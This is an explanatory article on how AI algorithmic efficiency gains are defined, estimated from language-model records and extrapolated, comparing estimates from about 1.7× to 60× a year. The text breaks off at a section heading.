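# Extrapolating AI's algorithmic efficiency gains, and whether high growth rates last

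## What algorithmic efficiency gains are and how they are extrapolated

An algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data cut the computation needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance. If a language model took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train last year, and a developer can now train an equally good one with a third as many, the gain is threefold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI development, estimates that the gains for language models have been several-fold a year, with wide error bars.

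Forecasters use such rates as an input. For instance, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* combines projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the price of computation. On its default settings, the model gives a high chance that AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth will arrive by 2050, though its developers do not present this as their considered view.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

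Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it depends on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, including both the prediction and the correction that follows it, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

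During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would score zero. A loss of 1.97 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% on geometric average. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 7 in this case.

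Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers, on the view that most of modern models' abilities come from training a good predictor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure has a gap because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Gains measured in loss therefore reflect only improvements in pretraining.

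Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, D. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

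Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the procedure used to fit the original constants had stopped too early. They refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from a published plot and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. The difference affects extrapolation because the old constants implied an ideal of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. With the new constants, Chinchilla's two penalties are 0.082 and 0.075, and its predicted loss is 1.97, of which only about 0.16 is open to improvement.

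For any compute budget there is a best split between parameters and tokens. If a developer always uses that split, the part of the loss above E (call it the excess loss) falls as a power of compute:

L − E = k × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

Here k is a constant that depends on the method, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the exponent. The refitted constants make γ about 0.18, so ten times the compute shrinks the excess loss by a third. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 would fall to 1.92 with ten times the compute and to 1.89 with a hundred times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this law as the standard form, and notes that the best split of compute between model size and training text minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on more text than that split would give.

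### How a better method shifts the curve

A graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute shows a rising curve for any one method. A better method, such as a new network architecture or cleaner training data, moves the curve to the left, which means it achieves the same performance with less compute or better performance with the same compute.

The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on the horizontal distance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

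1. Train a model the old way with compute C and record its performance.
2. Apply the new technique at the same C and record the better performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old way would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Suppose a technique cut Chinchilla's excess loss by a quarter, from 0.157 to 0.118. Achieving the same reduction by scale alone would take five times the compute, since 5^0.178 is about 1.33. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 5, although total loss fell by only 2%. The conversion raises the ratio of excess losses to the power 1/γ, about 5.6, so it magnifies errors in that ratio as much as real improvements.

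Davidson and colleagues had in mind techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth five times the compute overall, because extra compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks, while a calculator helps only with some. The gain also depends on which family of models supplies the old curve.

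Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the old ones counts as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. If a method lowers k and leaves γ unchanged, the new curve runs parallel to the old one and the gain is the same at every scale. If the method also makes the curve steeper, the gain depends on the amount of compute. An exponent 10% larger makes the gain grow as C^0.1, or by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

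*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the same problem with two dates. One could ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match those of 2020. People often treat the two answers as interchangeable. They are equal if the curves are parallel, but if the newer curve is steeper and both comparisons start from the same compute budget, the first answer is larger.

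### Growth factors and halving times

Some researchers report progress as a yearly factor, others as the time it takes for the required compute to halve. If it halves every h months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). Halving every 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. Progress of 3× a year means halving about every 7.6 months, and 10× a year means about every 3.6 months.

| Required compute halves every | Gain per year | Gain over five years, if the rate holds |
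|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 181× |
| 4 months | 8× | about 33,000× |

Steady growth of this kind curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary plot. On a logarithmic plot, where 1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100, a constant yearly factor becomes a straight line. The line's slope is the logarithm of that factor, so 2.8× a year is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. To extrapolate, a forecaster extends the line, which means raising the yearly factor to the power of the number of years. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, as the last column of the table shows. Two forecasters whose halving times differ by a factor of four end up with projections about 2,400-fold apart after five years.

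### The AlexNet measurement

The first well-known measurement in this style concerned image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took as their fixed level the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. That meant 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained later designs, mostly from open-source code with its suggested settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. OpenAI, where both worked, published the dated results, given here in FLOP:

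| Model | Date | Compute to match AlexNet | Gain since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44× |

A factor of 44 over seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one roughly every 16 months, which is equivalent to 1.7× a year. Moore's Law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, gave about 11× over the same period. Most of the 44× gain came from faster learning, as EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes through the training images where AlexNet needed 90. EfficientNet-b0 also needed about half as many operations per pass.

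The 44× figure depends on how efficiency was measured and on the task. AlexNet had very nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through its training data, and if its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported 30× instead. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. At a higher accuracy on the same photographs, they found that the required compute halved every 17 months, close to the 16 months they found at AlexNet's accuracy. In machine translation, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

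Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast, but they observed that Moore's Law dates from a time when chips had 64 transistors, or six doublings, and that naively extending it predicted personal computers and smartphones. They described a slowdown as a gain of perhaps 2× in five years. But *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an online essay, applied the 16-month halving time to machine learning in general, got about 160× by the end of the decade, and widened that to between 100× and 1000×. It also cautioned that new architectures can bring sudden leaps that a trend line misses. Its author later added a note expressing lower confidence.

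### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The AlexNet series measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best ability attainable at the largest compute. Catch-up progress affects how soon a smaller developer can reproduce what a leading one has done, while frontier progress affects how soon anyone can do something new. Researchers can estimate catch-up progress from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is harder to observe because it depends on how far the old methods would have to be scaled up to match the new ones, and nobody has done that training run.

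Hernandez and Brown made an estimate of that second kind in what they called a more speculative part of their paper. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25× efficiency gain over the same years, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The 25 comes from matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the 300,000 comes from the largest experiments of 2018, so the product holds only if efficiency gains at the small scale carried over to the large one. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low. Their series starts at AlexNet, so it leaves out gains from the ideas that made AlexNet possible, and they suspected that the step to a new ability usually involves a bigger gain than the refinements after it.

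Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the two measures diverge in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold by the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But distillation does little to raise the best ability attainable with the largest amount of compute, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A figure like the 16× to 60× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) therefore cannot be used directly to forecast what the leading models will do next.

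### The dispute over extrapolation

Forecasters disagree about how to extrapolate a measured growth rate, and recent data have sharpened the disagreement. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some forecasters use straight-line extrapolation, which assumes that the latest yearly growth factor will continue unchanged. Others doubt that assumption for three reasons. First, gains may arrive in jumps, with single improvements large enough to dominate the gains of several years. Second, extreme measured rates regress to the mean. They are partly due to chance, so the next measurement tends to be closer to average even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Third, the true growth rate can decelerate, which would slow progress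 even if the earlier rate had been measured accurately.

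## Estimating the recent rate of efficiency gains

Hernandez and Brown could retrain AlexNet and its successors because image classifiers of that size are cheap to train. Retraining several years of leading language models would cost far more than most researchers can spend, so they usually work from existing records: release dates, test scores, parameter counts and estimates of training compute. One of the two common procedures fits a scaling law that includes the calendar year as a variable. The other picks a level of ability, finds the cheapest models to reach it over time, and draws a line through them. Central estimates range from under 2× to about 60× a year, partly because the procedures measure different things.

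### A scaling law with the year in it

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard test texts: two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. For 231 models, they had all the data the method needs, which is the loss on the test text, publication date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D. They kept at most three of these models per paper, which removed about 50, so that a few papers with many similar models would not make the result look more certain than it was.

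They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the year Y even when the real model and dataset stay the same size:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

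where α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. A computer fit then finds the constants that best match the recorded losses. The exponents α and β capture how much a bigger model or dataset helps, while α_year and β_year capture how much a later date helps at the same size. Dividing one by the other converts years into size, so the times for effective data and effective parameters to double are

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

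T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of N and D add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. T_C is also the time in which the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves.

In the conference version of the paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues print the fitted constants, so a reader can follow the calculation through. For data, β is 0.030 and β_year is 0.038, which makes T_D about 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. For parameters, α is 0.083 and α_year is −0.001, which means no improvement at all. Nearly the whole gain therefore comes from the data term, and effective compute doubles about every 6.6 months. (Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave a median of 6.1.)

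The split between gains from better use of parameters and gains from better use of data is much less certain than the total. Neither α_year nor β_year is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because a fit that assigns more of the progress to parameters assigns less to data. Their sum was positive in about 95% of the resamples, which is good evidence that efficiency improved overall.

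### Why the two versions give different intervals

Both versions of the paper report that the required compute halved about every 8 months. The first gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Lowering the confidence level should make an interval narrower, so something else must have changed.

The main change is that the conference version's wider headline interval includes uncertainty about which formula is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of their formula, testing each on models left out of the fit. The first version's headline estimate, 8.4 months with a range of 4.5 to 14.3, comes from the one variant they preferred. The conference version's headline estimate, 7.5 months with a range of 1.7 to 22.5, comes from pooling the results of many variants. The preferred variant alone still had a fairly narrow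 interval in the conference version, at 3.3 to 11.3 months. The first version also contains a pooled interval from the ten best variants, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but it isn't in the headline.

The conference paper gives the level of the pooled interval as 90% in its abstract and 95% in its body, so the exact level is unclear. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, later wrote that the team had updated the data, which widened the interval, and that the economist Parker Whitfill had found a bug in the code that had little effect on the numbers.

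The pooled interval is better for forecasting because nobody knows which formula is correct, but it is very wide. Its range of 2 to 22 months means efficiency gains of 1.5× to 64× a year, compared with 1.8× to 5.3× for 5 to 14 months. Rounding matters at the fast end, because a doubling time of 1.7 months rather than 2 would raise the upper limit to about 133×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short doubling times.

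Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler procedure on the same records. The compute required to match the loss of Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For a more recent model, it halved every 16.6 months. Those rates are equivalent to gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year, at the slow end of the pooled interval. The researchers put less weight on these estimates because they depend on the choice of reference model, and few later models had both a matching loss and a known amount of compute.

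### Lines through the cheapest models

The same simple procedure gives much higher numbers on recent models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The steps are:

1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30.
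2. List the models that reached at least that score, in order of release.
3. Keep each model that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against time. Its slope is the rate of progress at that score.
5. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope was 16× a year, which means efficiency doubled about every three months. Scher also calculated an average weighted by how trustworthy each score seemed, which was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 60×. For the following year, Scher expected 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

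The slopes behind these averages varied enormously. At an index score of 45, the line implied a gain of about 30,000× a year. Slopes can be this steep when the models being compared came out close together. If two equally able models came out m months apart and the later one used r times less compute, the line through them implies a yearly gain of r^(12/m). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million×, a year. Efficiency did not improve fivefold in that month. More plausibly, OpenAI and xAI already differed in efficiency and happened to release their models close together.

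Errors in the compute estimates grow in the same way. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the yearly rate is off by a factor of 1.3 when the two models are four years apart, and by a factor of 81 when they are three months apart. The third step makes this worse because it selects for low compute, and so tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. An early run of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, before Scher corrected a few such estimates.

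Critics suggested that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×.

The gap between 16× and Ho and colleagues' 3× is partly because the two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure loss, which reflects only pretraining. Scher's data cover the years when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which raises benchmark scores a great deal. Scher's compute figures mostly leave out that later training, and they don't include the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers. Some of the compute that appears to have been saved has therefore moved to reasoning training and to answering.

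### Separating compute from methods

In most datasets the newer models have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by measuring the effect of compute within families of models. Meta's LLaMA 2, for example, came in several sizes trained by the same methods, so differences between the sizes should mostly reflect compute. They put models on a single scale of ability built from many benchmarks, and assumed that

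ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Across three LLaMA families, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b was calculated for each model. Among models at the frontier of ability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

Small differences in k change the estimated gain a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year. The LLaMA 3.1 family gave 0.12 and 20×, and the team could not explain why its slope was so low. Estimating k from all the models at once gave only 2.7× to 3.5×, but that approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, since the bigger models also tended to be newer.

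Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a similar idea with time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Working in logarithmic growth rates, they calculated

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth in training compute

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The estimate from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, was about 0.45. At that elasticity, if horizons double every seven months, for example, effective compute grows about 14× a year. Part of that is ordinary growth in training compute, and the rest is efficiency gains. The estimate of those gains from the full data was 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

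Whitfill and colleagues also noticed a problem with using model families. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models in the time-horizon data. They corrected for the difference using the Chinchilla formula. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate doesn't include this correction, which makes its k more uncertain.

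The estimates so far are:

| Source and method | Level held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), first version, preferred formula | Loss on test text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), conference version, pooled formulas | Loss on test text | 3.0× | 1.4× to 133× (90% or 95%) |
| The same, lines through cheaper models | Loss on test text | 1.7× and 2.0× | Not given |
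| Ho and colleagues (2025), slopes within families | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 4× to 20×, by family |
| The same, one regression on compute and date | Combined benchmark scale | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, lines through cheaper models | Combined benchmark scale | 10× (median) | 2× to 400×, by ability level |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Intelligence Index | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000×, by score |

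In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in a newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. He said his estimate might change from day to day and thought the evidence for any particular figure was poor, but he also thought such different methods were unlikely to agree on several-fold progress by coincidence. One of his checks compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggested 2× to 5× a year.

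The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use Epoch AI's compute estimates and several cover the same few model families. There is also a large gap in the data on post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, so Ho's 10× estimate relies partly on judgement about a stage that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

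### Developers choose how much compute to use

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a deeper objection to the 2024 model. The model's formula gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency, but some developers have better methods than others, and they choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good those methods are. Whitfill added a term ε for each developer's advantage over the year's average. Because ε is not observed, the fit attributes its effect to a variable that is.

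The direction of the error depends on whether the developers with the most data have better or worse methods. If they have better methods, both the data and the methods lower their losses, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data. It therefore overestimates β, the benefit of more data, and underestimates the rate of progress, which is β_year/β. But a developer with very good methods may instead get ahead with a modest dataset, while a rival with worse methods uses a large one to keep up. In that case the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress.

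Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about which error is more likely. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If bias explains the whole difference, and β_year is right, Ho and colleagues overstated the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of about nine. A halving time of 8 months would become 72 months, and a gain of 2.8× a year would shrink to about 1.12×.

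Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had offered one such reason, that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents give similar slopes.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. In the simulation, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45% a year in logarithmic terms, or about 1.6×. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and developer advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

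The family-based estimates give some reason to doubt the full ninefold correction. Models within a family share a developer and methods, so this kind of selection has little effect on the measured benefit of compute, yet the estimates are still 3.5× and 6× a year. But they cover later years and measure ability rather than loss, so they don't settle how fast loss-based efficiency grew before 2023. The cleanest way to avoid the selection problem is to run old and new methods at chosen amounts of compute, as researchers do in ablation and scaling experiments.

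### Better data and uncounted teachers

At 10× a year, six years of progress would multiply efficiency by a million. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho found it hard to see how the differences in their architecture and training algorithms could account for a gain that large. One explanation is that a large share of the gain came from better training data.

Ho summarises an argument by Beren Millidge, who points out that developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

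Training data can have a large effect even on simple measures of loss. Ho and colleagues cite a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training text, without increasing its total size, cut perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. In their fit, loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, which makes the change of text equivalent to about a 60-fold increase in compute. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, and later developers commonly included it, so part of the measured progress on Wikipedia text may reflect training on more of the same kind of text.

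Changes in how researchers run the tests can have a similar effect. Newer models read longer passages at once, which makes each next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues estimated that the yearly drop in loss from this alone might be 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress.

Estimates of efficiency gains from distillation usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, known as the teacher. Adding BERT's training compute to DistilBERT's brings the total to 103% of BERT's, which eliminates the thirtyfold gain. But counting all of the teacher's compute against one smaller model, or student, understates the gain, since the same teacher can be used to train many students.

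It's unclear how much of the overall rate distillation explains. In the 2025 study, the estimate was 6× a year without models known to be distilled and 5× with them, so distillation made little visible difference. But developers often don't disclose whether they used it, and some models in the "undistilled" group may have learned from larger ones.

For some forecasts the distinction doesn't matter, because better data lowers the compute needed for a given ability just as a better architecture does. It matters when a forecaster asks whether the gains can continue, because a company can switch from raw web pages to carefully filtered text only once, and the supply of better data may depend more on money or stronger teacher models than on new ideas.

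### Amodei's 4× a year and the problem of double counting

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He described a steady flow of improvements, which he called compute multipliers, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2×, and a few of about 10×. These included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. He started from a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which corresponds to the 16-month halving time in the AlexNet study, and thought the pace had probably sped up a lot since then.

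*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) disputes Amodei's figure of 4× a year. At that rate, seven years of work on language models would have improved efficiency about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer architecture itself and a correction to the balance between model size and data. Byrnes counts longer context windows, data and new kinds of training separately, and suspects that much of the remainder in Amodei's figure is double counting.

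Two examples show how that could happen. Suppose Anthropic uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and communication between them reduces this to 40%. If engineers fix the problem and get back to 60%, someone might record a 1.5× improvement in efficiency, although efficiency has only returned to its earlier level. In the other example, new chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers, and researchers adapt the training method to use them. If they count the saving as algorithmic progress, and someone else counts the chips' extra speed as hardware progress, multiplying the two figures counts the same saving twice.

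Readers raised several objections to Byrnes's argument:

- **The wording of the estimate.** Amodei said 4× "today", which doesn't imply 4× in every earlier year. If the rate had risen smoothly from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total over those five years would be about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4×. Byrnes accepted the point about wording but still read Amodei as implying at least 3,000× over seven years, since three multipliers of 10× would already make 1,000×.
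- **Missing innovations.** One commenter listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that Byrnes's main source on core algorithms had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that the commenter valued at about 2×. Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10× after such comments. An author of the source replied that it covered only the period up to 2023.
- **The line between data and algorithms.** Training with reinforcement learning creates a use for data that had little value before, and better algorithms produce better synthetic data. Another commenter argued that much of what Byrnes files under data, or under changes that don't count as efficiency, should therefore count as algorithmic progress.

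The commenter who listed the missing techniques also collected figures on the share of their chips' peak speed that developers achieved in large training runs. The figures ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, and one from 2025 was 39%. The commenter meant to show that Byrnes had overrated engineering optimisations, and Byrnes rewrote that part of the argument. The figures also support the suspicion of double counting, because years of engineering work seem mostly to have kept large clusters from becoming less efficient as they grew.

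Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has seen internal results that outsiders haven't. Without a breakdown from Amodei, outsiders can't tell how much of the 4× would remain under stricter accounting. Forecasters can avoid the problem in their own work by measuring training compute in FLOP, because using more of a chip's peak speed makes a training run faster and cheaper but doesn't change the number of operations.

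### What made nanochat 600 times cheaper

Byrnes tested the argument on nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia chips and costs $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months, which looks similar to the rate in Ho and colleagues' paper.

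Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.3× |
| Optimisations for the particular hardware and setup | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |
| All together | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, so the efficiency gain in training compute would be 5 × 8 = 40×, or about 1.7× a year. That's well below the 2.5× annual fall in cost, and close to the rate in the AlexNet study.

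The breakdown is mostly guesswork. The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other three factors to make the total come out right, without retraining nanochat on GPT-2's data or with GPT-2's algorithms. One commenter doubted that optimisations could have contributed much, since the TPUs used for GPT-2 typically run closer to their peak speed than modern Nvidia chips do. Nanochat is also an imitation of a seven-year-old model at a very small scale, so it provides little evidence about gains at the frontier.

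### Falling prices for running models

People sometimes cite the falling price of using AI models to support an estimate of training efficiency gains. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied those prices from April 2024 to late 2025. For each benchmark, it multiplied the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price on offer, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. On science and mathematics questions, that cost fell by 5× to 10× a year among models with the best available combination of score and price. On a software engineering benchmark, the study had only 21 data points, too few to rule out zero progress.

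Competition and cheaper chips account for part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose weights anyone can download and run, reasoning that rival providers would keep prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress in running models.

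This matches Ho and colleagues' 3× for training, but this figure is for running models. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text, while the cost of running a model depends on the number of parameters and the number of tokens it produces. Suppose a developer halves the parameters and trains on four times as much text. Training compute doubles, while the cost of producing each token falls by about half. If the smaller model performs as well as the larger one, the developer has made running the model more efficient but training it less efficient.

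Distillation can also lower running costs year after year. A commenter argued that it should help only once, after which small models improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes replied that as teacher models improve, a developer can distil a newer teacher into a smaller student and still match last year's score. This improves cheap models without reducing the compute needed to train the teachers.

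How fast prices fall also depends on the ability level. For the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. But the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models tend to be larger and write much longer chains of reasoning.

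## Projecting the rate in a straight line

A forecaster projects a rate by compounding it. At 3× a year, five years of efficiency gains come to 3⁵ = 243×. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, they come to 100,000×. Both rates are well within the range of current estimates, but the projections differ by a factor of about 400.

Training compute has also been growing, by 4× to 5× a year according to most of the estimates that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, collected in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025). Multiplying this yearly growth by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in effective compute. The table assumes that training compute grows 4× a year.

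| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain after five years | Growth in effective compute per year | Effective compute after five years | Time for effective compute to grow 100,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32× | 8× | about 33,000× | 5.5 years |
| 3× | 243× | 12× | about 249,000× | 4.6 years |
| 10× | 100,000× | 40× | about 102 million× | 3.1 years |
| 50× | about 310 million× | 200× | about 320 billion× | 2.2 years |

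The last column varies much less than the others. Moving from 3× to 10× a year multiplies the five-year efficiency gain by about 400 but brings a fixed target forward by only a year and a half. Forecasts of dates are therefore less sensitive to the rate than forecasts of efficiency gains, provided the forecaster knows how much effective compute the target requires, which is probably harder to estimate than the rate.

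Multiplying the two factors also assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace if compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which efficiency and compute are linked. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, which could not happen if efficiency kept improving at the same pace.

### Forecasts that use the line

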